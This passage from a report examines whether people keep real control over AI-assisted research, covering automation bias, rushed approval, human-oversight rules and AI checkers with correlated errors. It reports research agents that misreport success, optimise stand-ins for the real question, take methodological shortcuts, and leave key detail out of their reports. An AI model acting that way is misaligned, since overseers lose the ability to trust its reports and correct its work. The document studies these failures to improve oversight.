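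Here, AI "led" a task if it could do most of the work from a high-level prompt while people only supervised. Anthropic took this definition from a scale by Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. To apply the scale, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

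By that definition, when AI leads the work, people mostly set the questions and provide some supervision. The 26% shows how quickly this arrangement has spread inside one company, but not whether Claude chose the questions, since people could have written every prompt. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the worry that AI systems will move from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. An overall percentage can't show whether this has happened, because Claude might lead a quarter of the coding and none of the planning, or the reverse.

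It is also hard to know how far to trust one Claude model's ratings of another's work. Anthropic says it will bring in outside evaluators to monitor such measures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public knowledge of how far companies have automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

Epoch AI's own tests make AI look much less ready to direct research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models were given tasks from the group's everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye,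 2026) reported the previous round in October. The tasks in that round included planning research projects, and the two best models scored 65% on average.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because a model can do most of the work on a task and still produce something that a supervisor has to fix. But the trouble with key findings matters for control, because scientists often get their next question by noticing which result is surprising. A scientist who lets AI summarise a study may become less able to choose what to study next.

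### Turning points in a project

People can also choose a question and then lose it during the work. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies moments when this might happen. Over about six months, senior researchers ran AI agents on 26 projects in fields from robotics to biological imaging. They reviewed the projects several times a day and often corrected the agents' plans. Sun and colleagues turned 248 of these corrections into a test in which a model sees the project's records from just before the correction and chooses between the agent's plan and the researcher's.

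In one project, a small language model had scored zero on three groups of coding problems, and the agent planned to try a larger model. The researcher told it to keep the small model and look for suitable tasks. It later turned out that the scoring software had not been extracting the answers, so every model would have appeared to fail. Another agent, fitting a cloth simulation with six adjustable parameters, had fixed four at zero in every earlier run and planned to search the other two more finely. The researcher pointed out that nobody had ever measured those four values.

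The best model chose the researcher's plan 63.5% of the time, compared with 73.4% for human researchers who were new to the projects. With a medium amount of reasoning, four of the five models chose the agent's plan more than half the time. All five also did worse with the project's records than without them. The models, too, seem to have been anchored by choices that earlier agents had made.

Sun and colleagues used only decisions that a person had corrected, and kept mainly those on which the models' answers varied, so this doesn't show that AI agents usually make bad decisions. The kinds of mistakes the agents made may be more informative than how often they made them. In 122 of the 248 cases, the agent had tested a different claim from the one the project was about, or had optimised a stand-in for it. Without the correction, those projects would have investigated something other than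 the question a human had chosen.

Agents that choose their own directions show a similar tendency. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of six agents the main question from each of three recent papers, but not the findings. The agents then worked without human help in a simulated research community called Station. On average they rediscovered 62.7% of the findings, about three times as many as the best rival system, but they spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers find uninteresting or unpromising. Du and Chung warn of a "streetlight effect", in which agents pursue questions because they are easy and then justify them as important.

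Even experts often disagree about which project is worth doing. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model it tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. TASTE is close to a direct test of problem selection, and people still did better than the models. But it measures agreement with experts, so a model that recognized a good project before the experts did would score lower.

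As of late 2026, AI is better than experts at choosing experiments when the goal is clear, but probably worse at choosing the goal. People's likely advantage in choosing goals will help them keep that choice only if they use it. The researchers in Sun and colleagues' study kept their projects on course by checking them several times a day, and nobody can do that for hundreds of projects. A manager might reasonably accept slightly worse questions from AI in return for many more answers.

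### How tools change what seems worth asking

Tools can influence which questions people choose even if nobody asks them for suggestions. Ratti argues that control in science runs both ways. Scientists shape machine-learning systems by choosing their data and design, but using the systems also commits scientists to methods that can gradually change what they are trying to find out. In biology, the aim shifts from explanation towards prediction, because these systems predict well but don't supply the mechanisms that biologists' explanations need.

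Suppose the agency has good machine-learning tools and wants to know why its disease gets worse. It could spend years looking for the mechanism, or spend a month training a model to predict which patients will decline fastest. The official chooses the prediction project because it costs less and is more likely to succeed. Nobody has overruled her, and predicting decline is useful, but she might have chosen to look for the mechanism if her tools had been equally good at both.

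Similarly, when Du and Chung asked in one experiment how a type of neural network represents time, the agents often focused more on improving the network's memory than on how it remembers and forgets. They rediscovered only 41.9% of the original findings, their lowest score on the three questions.

There is also evidence that AI narrows the range of subjects scientists study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, apparently because AI works best where data is already plentiful. Adopting AI may therefore benefit a scientist even if it narrows her field.

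A drop of 4.63% is small, and the comparison can't prove that AI caused it. Scientists who adopt AI may already have been more drawn to popular, data-rich subjects. Most of the papers also used older forms of machine learning, so the comparison offers little evidence about systems that propose research questions. Those systems could narrow the range further or widen it.

People who think choosing the questions is enough can fairly reply that scientists have never chosen them freely. Scientists study what funders will pay for, what their colleagues find exciting and what their instruments can measure. Clinical trials concentrated on men long before AI. If people controlled science under those conditions, it isn't obvious why one more influence should change that. AI could even reduce some of the older influences, for example by suggesting a neglected subject to a scientist who would otherwise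 have chosen a fashionable one.

However, the older influences usually favoured different questions, because a charity, a government and a drug company want different things. A scientist whom one funder turns down can also apply to another. When many scientists consult the same few models, they are likely to get similar suggestions. Suppose 100 laboratories work on a disease that has 20 promising lines of research. If each laboratory picks a line at random, almost all 20 lines will probably have at least one laboratory. If 80 of the laboratories follow one model's top three suggestions and the rest still pick at random, the expected number falls to about 14, leaving about six lines with nobody working on them.

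A model's omissions are also harder to see than a funder's. Funders publish their priorities, and scientists complain about them. A model's tendencies come from training, and each user sees only the questions it suggests to her. Users could ask for unusual ideas, and developers could make their systems vary their suggestions more, but someone would first have to notice that different laboratories were getting the same suggestions.

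### Measuring who chooses

Institutions can find out whether people are still choosing the questions, but not from signatures. Anthropic could start by publishing separate ratings for tasks that consist of deciding what to work on. This would take little extra effort because it has already sorted its work into hundreds of categories. A rise from 0% to 10% in those tasks would be better evidence of who chooses the questions than a rise from 26% to 50% overall.

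To measure how much the system's ranking affects its officials' choices, the health agency could give them the same two proposals, A and B, and randomly vary which one the system recommends. Suppose 80% of officials choose A when the system recommends it, and 35% choose A when it recommends B. The recommendation then determines the choice of at least 45% of them. The agency could also tell half the officials something new, such as that patients with the disease care most about fatigue, without changing the system's list. If those officials choose differently from the other half, their own reasons still have some effect.

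To measure a model's influence, a funder could randomly assign scientists in one field to plan a project with model A, with model B, or without AI, and then compare how often two scientists in each kind of pair pick the same direction. If pairs who used the same model agree 40% of the time, and pairs who used different models agree 15% of the time, the model has a large influence on the direction scientists pick. The funder needs the group without AI because both models might suggest the same directions. Pairs who used different models would then also agree often, but pairs who used no AI would agree less.

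This experiment would miss the change that Ratti describes, because even the scientists without AI would have learned their subject with machine-learning tools. The funder could look for that change in its archives by counting how many applicants each year proposed to explain something and how many proposed only to predict it. If the share proposing to explain has fallen, the funder could offer some applicants enough money and time to look for a mechanism, and see how many of them return to explanatory questions.

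## Can people judge and reject what AI returns?

An official who has chosen her own question still has to decide what to do with the answer. Suppose the health agency's system returns a shortlist of 50 compounds, and one of them damages the heart. To keep it out of the trials, she needs information about how it got onto the list, enough competence to see the mistake, time to check, and the freedom to refuse. If any of these is missing, the compound will probably reach the trials. For example, a toxicologist with the full record and a free week to study it can't do much if the minister has already announced the trials.

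### What a final report leaves out

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much a supervisor can learn from an AI agent's own reports. They asked 4,799 questions about the state of the work on 37 coding tasks. Readers with the complete record recovered 92.7% of the answers, while readers with only the reports recovered 52.0%. When an answer was missing, the report had most often mentioned the relevant point but left out the supporting detail. The agents could answer 93.6% of the questions when asked, so a supervisor could have got most of the missing information, but only by knowing what to ask for.

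A correct answer can also hide a bad method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. It used a single fly instead of the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the benchmark marked the answer as correct, but with a slower fly the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer. Passi and Singh call the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The scientists noticed the problem only because they reviewed the agent's steps.

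Seeing that an answer is wrong may not be enough to fix it. In Wang and Wang's *The Observability Gap* (2026), an AI agent wrote code to build scenes, and people gave feedback on the scenes but not on the code. The agent never produced a scene in which every object was present, on the ground, plausibly sized and clear of the others. Many different bugs can produce the same visible fault, so the agent couldn't work out from the feedback what to change. The agent began to make progress when the researchers added a little information about the code.

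Developers of AI research systems often don't release what a reviewer would need. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of "AI scientists" by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (August 2026), examines 24 systems that carry out some or all of the research process. Developers had released the code for 83% of these systems, but had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap. They also cite an audit in which a research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though nobody had verified any of them.

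Scientists seem to know that they need more than an AI agent's answer. Ai2, a non-profit institute that builds AI tools for research, interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). Many were glad to hand over coding, paperwork and the processing of large datasets. But they wanted to check which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for, and which files it had opened. Ai2 sorts their concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. The scientists also wanted a say in which tasks agents take on and how they are evaluated.

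Seventeen people from Ai2's existing network can't represent science as a whole. But they asked for much more than the ability to choose the question, and the error with the flies was found by checking the method.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Even someone with the full record may miss a mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it.

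In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested whether 28 pathology experts could judge and reject an AI system's advice. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate in front of them. Overall, the AI made them more accurate. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing its wrong advice.

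On average, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Averaging your guess with an equally good adviser's usually improves it, but someone who moves halfway towards every suggestion is not checking the suggestions.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

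They also chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the planted errors had no effect on the three clean cases, the doctors were right in roughly 62% of the flawed ones. So they resisted the bad advice more often than not, but it still made them much less accurate. Both groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

Experience helps people reject wrong suggestions from AI, though perhaps not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced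 ones.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. Automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The agency's toxicologists may therefore be better at rejecting bad suggestions than the experiments imply, but an official who has never screened a compound probably won't be.

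The direction of an error also affects how well experts correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if the label said AI than if it said a person. When the score was too lenient, the label made no difference. If reviewers of compounds behave the same way, they will find it harder to correct a system that rejects too much. Patients won't complain about those errors either, because wrongly rejected compounds never reach them.

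Telling people to examine AI answers more closely may not be enough to make them reject wrong ones. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from misleading answers about rare blood diseases.

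### Approval under time pressure

A well-known example of hurried approval comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the outlets that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

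A person who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 in an hour. If the reported error rate was right, about 18 of them would be mistakes.

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported on errors that an Israeli intelligence officer had seen in the same war. A machine translation had confused the Arabic for "payment" with an identical word for part of a rocket launcher, and the person checking the translation missed it at first. The officer also found that the only evidence against some people was a spreadsheet of students taking an exam. He caught both mistakes, so a person could catch such errors, but only if someone opened the file. He worried that young officers under pressure to find targets would jump to conclusions.

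Experiments suggest that a little extra work or time pressure can make people worse at handling AI errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when a correction took extra work. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists a time limit for half the images. Under the limit, the pathologists did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often, but when they did, their new answers were further from the truth.

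Researchers rarely have to judge AI output in 20 seconds, but the amount of material can put them under the same pressure. Passi and Singh describe a team of five AI agents that had to find the two American presidential birthplaces furthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that agents can now run for days or weeks, which may leave a scientist with more work than she can review.

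A research system described in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. If a careful review takes five hours, one reader would need about 830 hours, or nearly 21 working weeks, to review them all. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of testing one in the physical world stays high. If they are right, asking more questions would mostly add to the hypotheses waiting to be tested.

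### Do limits on papers test understanding?

Scientific institutions have started to respond. Since October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, has accepted no more than two papers a month from each person. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, described the limit as a stopgap. Scientists submitted 40,363 papers in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. According to Times Higher Education, they submitted 42,152 in October, after the limit began.

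The two-paper limit doesn't test whether people understand what they post. Someone can post two papers she has never read, while a scientist who understands three has to hold one back. The limit may still do some good, because it gives people a reason to pick their best work. But it hasn't yet reduced the total number of papers posted.

STOC, a major conference in theoretical computer science, comes closer to testing whether authors understand their papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its committee worries that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors may submit at most five papers each, and their names and submissions are public. The conference listed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions, so these rules haven't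 kept the numbers down either.

Unlike a cap, a video requires the author to put the argument into words, and colleagues can see if she does it badly. But she can read out a script that an AI system wrote, and nobody can interrupt to ask what would happen if one assumption failed. Answers to ten minutes of live questions would be much harder to fake. Ten minutes for each of 1,665 papers would take about 278 hours, or less than three hours each for 100 reviewers. The conference could also limit the questions to papers it was about to accept.

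### The cost of saying no

A person can know that an answer is wrong and still approve it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a system that advises caseworkers on whether people qualify for benefits. According to a public register, the caseworker has the final say. But a participant in the study pointed out that the register can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time and may have to justify any departure from Avola's advice in a report that quality-control staff then check.

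Suppose the agency had such a rule, and approving a compound took the official two minutes while refusing one took 40 minutes of writing. If she doubted eight of the 50 compounds and refused them, the full list would take her nearly seven hours, compared with 100 minutes if she approved everything. She has formal authority over every entry, but the extra time needed for refusals makes it harder to turn that into real authority.

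The agency has good reason to ask officials to explain refusals, since refusals can be mistakes too. It could treat approvals and refusals more evenly by requiring a short reason for every decision, or by auditing a random sample of approvals as strictly as it audits refusals. It also needs a fallback, because few officials will refuse a list if the only alternative is to cancel the trials.

### Rules that require a human check

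Many governments let public bodies use algorithms on condition that a person can override them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, so an official can avoid the restriction by signing off on what the algorithm produces. Others require that people keep their discretion, or that their involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at telling which recommendations to override. American judges, for example, regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm would have released.

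Green's larger complaint is that these rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. It still allowed courts to use the scores in sentencing, with a list of warnings, because judges kept their discretion. Green thinks that if the tool wasn't good enough to use without a judge correcting it, the court should have asked for a better one or done without. These rules also make the person who signs off a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame instead of the leaders who chose the system.

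Later experiments support much of this. The European Commission's research centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the professionals often rejected the advice, following it in 55% of cases, but rejected it no more often when it was biased. According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), using the fair system did reduce gender bias, so the system's design protected applicants better than human checking did.

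*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment that comes close to testing the claim about legitimacy. Adding a human monitor made people more willing to use automated advice, but the final decisions became less accurate. The monitors were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones. These results are roughly what Green feared, although the experiment measured people's willingness to use advice, not a legislature's willingness to approve a system.

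Green's evidence comes mostly from courts, police and welfare offices, where staff predict what a person will do and may never learn whether they were right. Researchers can rerun an analysis or do another experiment, so their checks could work better. Even Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Green still wants algorithms to be supervised. He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed human checks work, and to get public approval. Under that rule, the health agency would have to show that its toxicologists catch bad compounds before relying on their checks.

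### Can AI check AI?

If people are slow and easily swayed, AI systems could do much of the checking. They are cheap enough to run on every entry on the shortlist, and they can read all of a 7,230-word log. But a checker that resembles the system it checks is likely to make the same mistakes.

*The second half of harness design* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models. On one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were highly correlated even between models from different companies. Suppose one model checks another's work, and both are wrong about the same 50 questions. At that rate, they would give the same wrong answer to about 30 of them, so comparing their answers would flag only about 20.

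Ding and colleagues give another reason to doubt AI judges, which is that they tend to give higher marks to text they find predictable, and developers train models to produce predictable text. A model therefore tends to give its own text higher marks. A panel of models helps only as far as the models differ, and a debate between similar ones can end in confident agreement on a wrong answer.

The agency needs a checker that fails on different compounds from the worker, which a different brand name doesn't guarantee. Ding and colleagues put most weight on evidence that the worker could not have written itself, such as a test result or a measurement withheld from it. In mathematics, a proof checker provides such evidence. The agency could withhold laboratory results for some of the compounds and compare them with the system's predictions. It could also give the checker the raw data without the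 worker's conclusion, so that the conclusion cannot influence the checker. Before buying a checker, the agency should find out how many of the worker's known errors it catches.

AI can also help direct people's attention. Pal and Mueller built a tool that maps a large collection of AI-written papers and highlights common weaknesses and unusual results, so that experts can decide which papers to read. They warn that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they review. But their tool relies on an automated reviewer's scores and comments, so the map won't show weaknesses that the reviewer misses.

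A checker is more useful to the official if it gives her something she can verify. If its output is only "Compound 31 is unsafe," she has to trust a second machine. She could confirm a statement like "The heart data for compound 31 come from a trial that excluded people over 60" in a few minutes and then decide for herself.

### Losing the skill to check

Someone has to be able to confirm what AI returns, and people may lose that ability if they stop doing the work. The evidence so far comes mainly from medicine, and it is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so other changes may have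 contributed to the drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

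| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while using AI, but neither group was significantly better or worse after using it than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The trial included 13 doctors and a few months of AI use, so it could easily have missed a small or slow decline.

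In both countries, the doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves. Toxicologists who only set questions would stop screening compounds altogether, so they could lose more skill than the Polish doctors did, and new toxicologists might never learn to screen at all. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes a proposal for specialists in validating AI-assisted work. This would help, but those specialists would need to learn the subject somewhere. One young biologist told Ai2 about deliberately limiting AI use to learn skills to teach students. The agency could do something similar by having its toxicologists screen a few dozen compounds a year without help and including the cost in the system's budget.

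### What a fair test would measure

Counting how often people overrule the system is a poor way to measure oversight, because someone who refused compounds at random would overrule it often. Yet Green found official guidance that treats frequent disagreement as a sign that a human check is meaningful. A bare record of approvals and refusals doesn't help either. Ding and colleagues note that careful approval and rubber-stamping look the same in such a record.

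The agency could instead include compounds whose effects it already knows, without telling reviewers which ones they are. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 compounds over a year, 100 of them harmful.

| | Harmful compounds refused | Safe compounds refused | Total refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer A | 70 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 160 |
| Reviewer B | 30 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 300 |

Reviewer B overrules the system almost twice as often as Reviewer A, but she refuses the same share of harmful and safe compounds, 30%, so her judgement adds nothing. Reviewer A can tell harmful compounds from safe ones, but whether her reviews are worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. If approving a harmful compound is 20 times as bad as refusing a safe one, she prevents a loss of 1,400 and causes a loss of 90. If the two errors are equally bad, the agency would do slightly better to approve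 everything.

The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations in one group were wrong, but a reviewer whose system errs once in 50 cases has much more opportunity to stop paying attention. The agency should also record how well the system and the toxicologists each perform alone, so that it can work out what the person contributed to the combined score. Someone outside the review has to remove any harmful compound the reviewers miss, so that it doesn't reach a volunteer.

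To find out what is holding reviewers back, the agency could change one condition at a time for a randomly chosen half of them.

| What may be missing | What half the reviewers get |
| --- | --- |
| Information | The full record of the run, not just the system's report |
| Competence | Regular practice at screening compounds without AI |
| Time | Twice as long for each compound |
| Freedom to refuse | No extra paperwork for a refusal |

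If reviewers catch 40% of the harmful compounds in the usual time and 70% when given twice as long, the agency needs more reviewers or a shorter list. If practice improves their detection rate but extra time doesn't, hiring more people with the same training won't help much.

Planted errors only include mistakes that somebody thought of. The agency can partly address this by testing reviewers on old drugs that everyone believed were safe until a trial showed otherwise, as long as neither the reviewers nor the system can look up what happened. It should also track each refused compound and count how many went into trials anyway.
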